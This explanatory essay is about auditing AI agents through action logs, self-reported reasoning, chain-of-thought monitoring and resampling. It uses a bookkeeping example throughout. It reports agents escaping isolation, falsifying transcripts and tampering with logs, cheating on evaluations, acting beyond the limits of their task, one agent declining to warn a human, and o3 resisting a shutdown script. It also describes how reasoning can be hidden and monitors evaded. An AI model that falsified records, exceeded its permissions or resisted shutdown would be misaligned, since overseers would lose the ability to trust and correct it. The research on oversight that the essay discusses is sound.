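The 02:36 posting might be an error. The agent could have seen a genuine bank charge elsewhere on the statement and confused the two amounts. An ambiguous instruction might also have caused it. The company may have told the agent to "post small unexplained differences to sundry expenses" without making clear whether 412 euros counts as small. Or the agent may have found no explanation and labelled the money a bank charge to make the books balance.

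Each explanation makes this entry about equally likely, so the entry gives the auditor little reason to prefer one. Other parts of the record may help. The instructions would show whether anyone had mentioned small differences, and the statement would show whether there was another charge the agent could have confused with this one. If the agent had posted every difference under 500 euros to the same account for a year and listed them all in its notes, an ambiguous instruction would be the best explanation. If its notes had left out only the postings that lacked a document, the auditor should suspect a shortcut.

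These comparisons change how likely each explanation is, but they may not settle which is correct. A confused agent might leave a posting out of its note because it believes the charge is genuine, and an agent taking a shortcut might leave it out to avoid questions. The company can correct the ledger in either case, but to prevent a repeat, it needs to know whether to rewrite the instructions, improve the agent's reading of bank statements or stop relying on the agent for this work.

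### Comparing commitments with evidence

Few people have time to read several hundred tool calls closely. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a long trace into a report on which of the agent's steps had evidence to support them.

The method divides the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "account for every difference between the ledger and the bank statement". For each step, it determines whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled. It then looks for external evidence, which comes from the agent's surroundings (such as a search result), and internal evidence, which comes from the agent itself (such as a note it wrote or text it entered into a tool). A language model proposes these judgements and cites the part of the trace that supports each one, and ordinary software rejects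 those without proper support.

The method reports a mismatch if the agent treats a requirement as settled without evidence for this in the trace, or if the evidence is there but the agent carries on as if the requirement were still open. In tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, both people and language models rated explanations based on these reports as more faithful to the trace than explanations a language model wrote directly from it.

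Vineis and colleagues do not try to judge whether the agent's final answer is correct. They assume that the trace contains enough information to reconstruct what the agent did, and they note that a mismatch alone does not show that a tool failed or that the agent's knowledge was wrong.

The distinction between internal and external evidence is especially useful for the ledger because the agent wrote the memo "bank charge" itself, and nothing from the bank supports it. If the memo counted as evidence that the difference was explained, the method would label the posting "self grounded" and treat the agent's behaviour as consistent with the evidence. A manager should therefore look separately at every requirement that has only internal evidence.

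With this method, the auditor infers what the agent is committed to from what it does next, and so can't distinguish a sincere mistake from a shortcut. An agent that wrongly believed in the bank charge and one that invented it would both treat the difference as settled. The auditor would find the 02:36 posting much faster, but would still have the same three explanations for it.

### Reasons that the agent records itself

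Vispute and Kadam try to fill this gap by asking the agent for its reasons as it works. At each step, the agent records why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result and how this changed its plan. At the end, it gives a verdict, its level of confidence and the supporting evidence. In its record for 02:36, the ledger agent might give its intention as "post the missing bank charge" and its conclusion as "difference explained".

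Because every record has the same fields, a company can analyse thousands of them together. It can check how often a human expert disagrees with the agent when the agent's stated confidence is below 0.7, or what kind of evidence most often precedes a wrong diagnosis. These questions are much harder to answer from free text, because a reason may appear in the first sentence of one run and be missing from another.

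Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that these fields contain what the agent reports about its reasoning, which may not match what happened inside the model. The agent may make up a coherent story afterwards or fill the fields with plausible phrases that mean little. Different models also explain themselves in different styles, and asking for reasons may produce more words without more insight. The independent logs record only actions, so they can't show whether the reported reasoning is accurate.

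Vispute and Kadam defend the records by comparing them with doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported and still useful for review. They also suggest checking whether stated intentions match actions. If an agent writes that it is ruling out a network fault, for example, it should run a network check. This would catch careless entries, but not an agent that wrote "post the missing bank charge" and then posted one it had invented, because the stated intention and the action would match. They have tried their system on one agent in regular use and say testing on a wider range of work is still under way.

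### When watching actions is enough

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how people oversee AI systems and how this could become harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They conclude in the executive summary that monitoring only a model's actions is not sufficient, but provides a "floor for oversight" on tasks where harmful actions are "obviously incriminating".

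If the ledger agent transferred money to an unknown account or deleted the invoices, the log would be enough to justify stopping it, whatever its reasons. A 412-euro posting to sundry expenses wouldn't be enough, since honest bookkeepers make such postings too. But if the company required every posting to cite a document, an entry without one would break the rule, whether the agent was confused or cutting corners. The agent could still cite the wrong document, as the models in *FinBalance* often did, so someone would have to check the documents as well.

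According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagreed about whether it will be enough to monitor actions and to block, reverse or re-run suspicious ones. If it is, developers need less evidence in advance about what a model is trying to do, but otherwise they need to establish before releasing a model that it won't misuse its access.

An audit can also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that meaningful oversight requires people to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Some actions are also irreversible. An auditor can correct a wrong ledger entry the next morning, but may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

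### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

A large investigation in the summer of 2026 tested how much an action record can reveal when the agents have interfered with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, had outside advisers check its key findings.

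It also invited outsiders to study how the agents behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, including the written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

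The transcripts could establish in detail who did what. To test how complete they were, METR took 100 random messages and searched for the action that had sent each one. It found the exact tool call for 93, linked six more to an agent or to a script an agent had written, and could not trace the remaining one.

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the estimates on about 139,000 known times, and half were within about 12 seconds. Where clock readings were sparse, some estimates were off by hours. The estimates were accurate enough to establish how the attack developed over several days, but not always which of two actions close together in time came first.

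The record was incomplete and sometimes false. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that they covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so they did not match what had actually run. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognise, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, because a successful falsification would be hard to see in the transcript. Agents also tried to edit logs after the fact, but the logs they could reach weren't the ones that the investigators used, and METR found no case in which agents changed those used in the investigation.

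The findings also depended on which records the investigators had. OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators didn't learn that some tool calls were false until they received a much fuller set on their third visit. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. Passi and Singh recommend that companies give auditors a right to the records of an incident, so that an inquiry doesn't depend on the company's cooperation.

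Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. One of these agents mistakenly left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis agents' work but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

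Developers that routinely review their agents' transcripts face a similar problem, and outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial examples of attacks, but not how often those examples reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, this doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtler ones.

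The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to determine their motives. They searched the transcripts for any attempt to warn a human about what was happening and found none. The actions alone could support that finding. But the reasoning showed that between three and six agents had considered warning a human, and that one of them had dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task. An audit of actions would not have distinguished these agents from the hundreds that never mentioned the possibility.

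The agents' reasoning also suggests a different motive for falsifying the records than their actions do. In the cases that METR examined, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer, which they thought would read their transcripts and reject any solution they had reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI was not running any such check. If the agents described their motives accurately, they tampered with the evidence because they were wrong about how they would be graded. Someone who saw only their actions would probably conclude that they were hiding the attack from people.

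## Written reasoning as evidence of how an agent decided

METR's investigators could explain why some agents falsified records only because the agents had written about it as they worked. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the inquiry, said explaining the falsification would have been much harder without this text.

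The finance manager could use the ledger agent's reasoning in the same way. The log left three explanations for the 02:36 posting: an error, an ambiguous instruction or a shortcut. Suppose it had written one of these lines just before the posting:

- "Line 88 is a bank charge, which accounts for the difference."
- "The instructions allow small differences to go to sundry expenses."
- "Nothing matches. If I call it a bank charge, the books will balance."

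Each line fits one explanation much better than the others.

Reasoning has helped to separate explanations like these in tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. That counts against the explanation that the model didn't know the limits. Ambiguity probably still played a part, because the behaviour became much rarer when AISI spelled the limits out. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models in AISI's July study of cheating also considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it.

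All of this assumes that the agent's written reasoning is related to its actions. The way models produce that text gives some support for the assumption.

### Why a model writes before it acts

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose a token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each of which does a round of calculation on the previous layer's results. It then adds the token to the text and goes through the same layers again to choose the next one.

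A standard model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 rounds of calculation in a row for each token. If a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, because the text is the only route from the last layer back to the first. The text serves as working memory, like the paper someone uses for long division.

Suppose a customer pays 18,460 euros in one transfer to cover some of 40 open invoices, and the agent has to find out which ones. It tries a combination, writes down the total, sees that it is 310 euros too high and swaps one invoice for another. Each total it writes affects what it tries next, so anyone who reads this text is reading part of the calculation.

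Developers improve this kind of reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models learning this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The training makes text that helps a model reach good results more common, but it doesn't directly reward an accurate account of the model's reasons, so the text may be accurate only where accuracy helped the model reach those results.

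*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses the working-memory argument to build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a model can't do something dangerous without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a chance to catch it. This holds even if the model can solve harmless problems without writing anything. The argument fails if the model can do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning, or if it writes in some kind of code.

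But posting 412 euros to sundry expenses takes hardly any calculation. An agent that needed thousands of words for the 18,460-euro transfer could decide on that posting without writing any of its reasoning down. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in most of the cases where AISI caught it cheating. The working-memory argument gives the manager some protection against an elaborate fraud, but much less against a small shortcut, which is probably the more common problem in bookkeeping.

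### When the text isn't the reason

A model may also write text that it doesn't need. If someone asks for 7 times 8, the model might add up seven eights in writing even though it could have given the answer at once. Changing one of the sums would then make no difference to the answer, and the text would be a poor guide to how the model reached it.

Even text that the model needs can be incomplete. The ledger agent might write two paragraphs about bank charges without mentioning a comment in last month's file, "please, no open items this time", that made it more likely to close the difference.

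The written reasoning may instead be a justification. Even though the model writes it before the answer, the model may favour an answer from the first word and then write arguments for it. People do the same when they list the pros and cons of a flat they have already decided to rent.

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Students whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to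 name Tide, but they said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead report a plausible cause. Outsiders who hear only a description of the situation tend to guess the same causes. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause happens to be plausible. A language model has been trained on many plausible reasons for bookkeeping entries. If it explains itself in the same way, the manager will get correct explanations in ordinary months, when the agent acts for the usual reasons, and a wrong one in the month when it takes a shortcut.

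Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had chosen, so the comparison fits self-report better than written reasoning. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud during a task provide better evidence, because they voice what is in their working memory instead of theorising about causes. Written reasoning is closer to thinking aloud, and the model also takes its own earlier words as input as it continues. But thinking aloud still misses any influence that never reaches working memory, and the position of the stockings apparently never reached it.

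### The hint test

Nisbett and Wilson had arranged the stockings themselves, so they could tell that the shoppers' explanations were wrong. Researchers can do something similar with a model by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

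Anthropic researchers ran this test in April 2025. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of saying they had used the hint.

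Both models are now old, and their rates may be far from those of a current one. The figures do illustrate how little silence proves. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model did or didn't use a hint, and that a model which didn't use it never mentions it. If a model that used the hint mentions it 25% of the time, then it stays silent 75% of the time, and the probability that it used the hint, given that its reasoning doesn't mention one, is

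$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

The silence lowers the reader's estimate only from 50% to 43%, but a mention would settle the question under these assumptions. As with the log in the earlier example, a mention in written reasoning is often much stronger evidence than silence.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that the hint test is too strict. In a paper for the ACL conference in July 2026, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the steps don't explicitly mention it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

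A bookkeeping example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a note in the company's files mentions that the bank raised its fees in June. The agent reads the note, looks up the new fee schedule, finds a charge of 412 euros and posts it to the ledger. Its written reasoning describes the search and the charge but not the note. Under the hint test, this reasoning would count as unfaithful, although every written step was real and led to the result.

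The objection is weaker when the missing influence is what makes the method unacceptable. If the agent had found the answers from last year's auditor and worked backwards from them, a list of genuine steps would mislead the manager about the main thing they wanted to know. The hint test's score alone can't distinguish this kind of omission from a harmless one, or either from an invented justification, which is worse than both.

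### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Faithfulness* is how well written reasoning reflects what produced the action or answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect an agent's misconduct from the available evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes actions and outputs in that evidence, so an agent that writes no reasoning can still be monitorable if its misconduct is obvious from the log.

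Suppose the agent writes, "The manager is in a hurry, so I'll label this a bank charge," when its training made it favour balanced books whether or not anyone was in a hurry. The text is unfaithful about the motive, but any competent monitor would still flag it. Another agent's text might be faithful but useless to a monitor, because it is written in a private shorthand that drives the agent's calculations but that nobody else can follow.

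For this reason, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* does not require reasoning to be completely faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also sets faithfulness aside and measures two simpler properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The paper uses hard problems that the model has solved, so a gap in the text suggests that the model did some of the reasoning outside it. The scores are a lower bound on monitorability because an AI monitor might understand text that a person can't. They would not reveal text that a model had written to mislead its readers.

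The first of the manager's three claims depends on neither property. The manager can check this ledger against the documents, and the reasoning is useful mainly for deciding which entries to check first.

The claim that future ledgers will be right depends more on faithfulness. Suppose the agent writes that it matches payments by invoice number but actually matches them by amount. The two methods agree until two suppliers charge the same amount. A manager who believed the text would wrongly expect the agent to handle that case.

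Monitorability is usually enough to check the claim that the agent used acceptable means. The manager needs to find out about an unsupported entry but can leave its deeper cause to the software vendor. The exception is conduct that is wrong only because of the agent's reason for it. If an agent pays one supplier late because of the owner's nationality, the record looks ordinary, and the manager could learn the reason from the agent's written reasoning only if that reasoning were faithful on that point.

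### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change a task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In the second, they use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and ask the monitor which method the model used. In the third, the misconduct is visible in the result, and they check whether the monitor can find it in the reasoning.

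The study found that in practical settings, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also helped it oversee a stronger agent, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies improved results further.

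To score a monitor, researchers must know which runs contained misconduct. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that this is often hard to determine from a model's actions and output, so researchers use rules of thumb that mislabel some cases. The 412-euro posting would be hard to label. If researchers label it as misconduct, and a monitor reads the reasoning and correctly concludes that the agent was confused, the monitor's score goes down.

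### How much models now solve without writing

The working-memory argument weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, AISI published a report on this and related trends, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), based on its tests of models before their release. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

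凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before it could solve only those that take about six minutes.

A separate test found something similar on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts without written reasoning. The estimate is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

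These figures don't show that an agent could plan a 40-minute fraud without writing out its reasoning. All the information in a mathematics problem is available at the start, whereas an agent learns about its surroundings as it works and has to keep track of what it finds. But its tool calls stay in the text it reads, so it can use them as notes. In any case, deciding to mislabel 412 euros takes far less thought than solving a competition problem.

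In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues investigated what drives the change by tracking how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. A model can do more without written reasoning as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

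That result is uncomfortable because developers train the underlying model to predict text well, and they can hardly give that up the way they can give up penalties on written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that more reinforcement learning could make reasoning less legible. It also described a less obvious risk. The same parts of the network may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good could make its reasoning look good too.

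### Control over the text

OpenAI measures how well a model can control its reasoning by giving it instructions about how to write that reasoning while it solves a problem, such as using only lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a particular phrase. The test, called CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. When OpenAI and several universities introduced it in March 2026, 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

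Those scores are already history. Financial Express gives the later results for passages of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning and found that recent models did this better than earlier ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that they still struggled to do it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to tests with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. Recent models also escaped a monitor's notice more often than earlier ones in tests that pushed them to do so.

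A model's ability to keep something out of its written reasoning makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of how it decided, even if the model never uses that ability. When models could hardly control their reasoning, a monitor that found nothing suspicious could assume that an agent planning to force the balance would probably have revealed the plan in its text. That assumption is much less safe with a model that can control its text more than half the time.

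Even without any such instruction, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misconduct than that of earlier models in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, but if the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misconduct it failed to detect.

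Opinions differ on how useful it still is to monitor written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI should expect such monitoring to have little value where it matters, now or soon, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. OpenAI similarly thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since it has found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. AISI's view seems better supported for now, but it depends on some misconduct needing long written reasoning, and the jump from six minutes to 40 suggests that such cases are quickly becoming rarer.

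### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

A comparison from November 2026 raises a separate doubt about whether monitors can make good use of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test that AISI ran in a security simulation with no real systems. GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

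Out of 100 violations, then, the monitor caught 81 when it read only the actions and 49 when it also read the reasoning. Suppose the manager's software used such a monitor, and that it raised a false alarm on 5% of honest nights either way. A night without a flag would lower an initial suspicion of 5% to about 1% if the monitor had read only the actions, but only to about 2.7% if it had also read the reasoning.

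Exame reports only the missed violations, so the false-alarm rate in that example is invented. The real rate would help explain the misses. If the reasoning also made the monitor raise far fewer false alarms, the monitor may just have become more lenient, and lowering the threshold for a flag could let it catch many of those violations again. If false alarms stayed the same or rose, the monitor had become worse at telling violations from honest work.

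According to Exame, the system card doesn't explain the drop or give the number of records. A difference this large could easily be chance with 20 records, but not with several hundred.

The agent's explanations may have persuaded the monitor. An unsupported posting in a log looks less suspicious after a paragraph on how banks charge fees. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research that found this kind of effect, and warns that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

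The monitor and the agent also came from the same developer. AISI points out that related models may have similar blind spots, so a justification that satisfied GPT-6 Astra could satisfy GPT-6.2 Astra for the same reason. A monitor from another company would help test this, but OpenAI had asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models, as a temporary restriction. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

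Length is another possible explanation, since a few incriminating tool calls are easier to overlook among thousands of words of ordinary planning. Researchers could check this by adding the same amount of irrelevant text to the action record. The labels might also explain part of the difference. If the reasoning showed that some violations were honest misunderstandings, the monitor could have been right to excuse the agent but still been scored as missing them. This seems unlikely to account for the whole difference, but two percentages aren't enough to rule it out.

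This result is the opposite of what *Monitoring Monitorability* found, and changes in the models may partly explain the difference. Reasoning helps a monitor when it contains admissions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains fewer admissions than earlier models' did, and what remains may be mostly justification. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. Better reasoning from the agent wouldn't fix a failure at that last step, and the two percentages don't show whether the failure occurred there or earlier.

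The Hugging Face investigators, who found the reasoning so valuable, also had a different task from AISI's monitor. They already knew from the actions that an attack had taken place, and they read the reasoning to find out why. The monitor had to decide whether anything was wrong while reading the agent's account of its own conduct. Similarly, a manager who has already noticed that the 412 euros have no document can ask what the agent was thinking and treat "bank charge" as a claim to check, but one who reads about the bank charge first may never look for the document.

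## Testing why an agent acted: re-running it and reading its activations

The manager can test the agent's "bank charge" explanation by experiment as well as by looking for a document. Suppose the agent wrote that line 88 of the bank statement was a bank charge and accounted for the difference. If that was its reason, removing line 88 should change what it does next. The software supplier can copy the transcript up to 02:36, delete line 88 and let the agent continue from there. This is *resampling*, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the transcript, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

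One re-run shows little, because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. The supplier might do 100 runs from the original transcript and 100 from the edited one. If 60 of the original runs post the 412 euros and only 10 of the edited ones do, line 88 had a large effect on the decision. If the figures are 60 and 58, it had little or none. In that case, the agent may have been about to post the money anyway, or it may have found another line that looked like a bank charge. The supplier would have to read some of the edited runs to find out which.

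### The belief that Anthropic first accepted

The fullest public use of these methods concerns a 2026 incident. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while writing that the systems were simulated. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic accepted the stated belief and described this case and two others as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have thought their targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that conclusion in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it thought the reasoning was biased, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

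If Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, the main thing to fix is the exercise. But if the evidence hardly affected what it did, the problem is in the model and will remain after the exercise is fixed.

There are at least three alternatives to an honest mistake. A *biased* agent believes what it writes, but only because it reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. An *indifferent* agent does the same thing whether or not the target is real. A *dishonest* agent believes the target is real and writes otherwise. Each should respond differently to an experiment, at least roughly:

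| Explanation | Sees the same evidence without the history | Gets stronger evidence that the target is real | Answers a question in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Still judges the target simulated | Changes its mind and stops | As it does in public |
| Bias | Judges the target real | Explains much of the evidence away | As it does in public |
| Indifference | Could go either way | May admit the target is real, but continues | As it does in public |
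| Dishonesty | Judges the target real | Keeps denying it | Admits more |

An agent can fit more than one row. Someone who badly wants to finish a job may misread the evidence and also care too little about what it means.

### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

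Part of that gap arises because Anthropic required the copies to answer, while the original agent could ignore the question. But even when the original agent took a position on an output, it called the output real only about 1.5% of the time.

The history also gave the original agent a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions had described one, but the outputs it saw should have outweighed that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After seven independent outputs, the odds would be 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The outputs weren't independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would have produced all of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically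 tested whether it was in a simulation.

An internal research model in another of the incidents did run such tests and still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It judged that 31% of its evidence came from real systems, while separate copies of the model put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the transcript, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke.

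### Changing the evidence

To test whether the stated belief affected the actions, Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two early points in the transcript. Anthropic edited the preceding tool output, or added one, to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. Another model then generated the tool outputs for the next few turns.

The edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to its harmful plan, showing it signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with either version. In one run, it wrote that the target was probably either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

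When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, however, Mythos 5 abandoned the original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the facts could stop it, but only when they left no room for doubt. A bookkeeper with the same attitude would post the 412 euros unless the bank had confirmed in writing that it hadn't made the charge.

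Reminders of the task's limits worked best when they were recent. If the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. That fell to 55% after one turn of its own work and to 40% after three. It never stopped in the runs without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the agent's recent activity outweighs an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An instruction that the finance manager gives at six in the evening might similarly have less effect by half past two, though nobody has measured this for bookkeeping.

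In these experiments, a resampled agent starts with a history in which it has already done some of the things under investigation. It may continue simply because it has begun, and more runs won't remove this weakness. The edits and the simulated tools may also look odd to the model. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results, so it trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

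Resampling can also show that a model's good behaviour is less reliable than a single transcript suggests. The internal research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. The chance would be lower if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

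### When clearer instructions change the apparent motive

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, which was outwardly similar but seems to have had a different reason. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was in scope, because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise.

Anthropic tested this with two kinds of edit. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system in about 69% of runs without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so its behaviour depended on whether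 it thought it had permission, not on further proof that the company existed. An action trace would not have been enough to determine the two models' motives, but the edits helped distinguish them because different edits changed each model's behaviour.

Opus 4.7 still wasn't careful. It questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to test a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had.

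The same kind of experiment had been central to a dispute in 2025. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models interfered with the script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown, and many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

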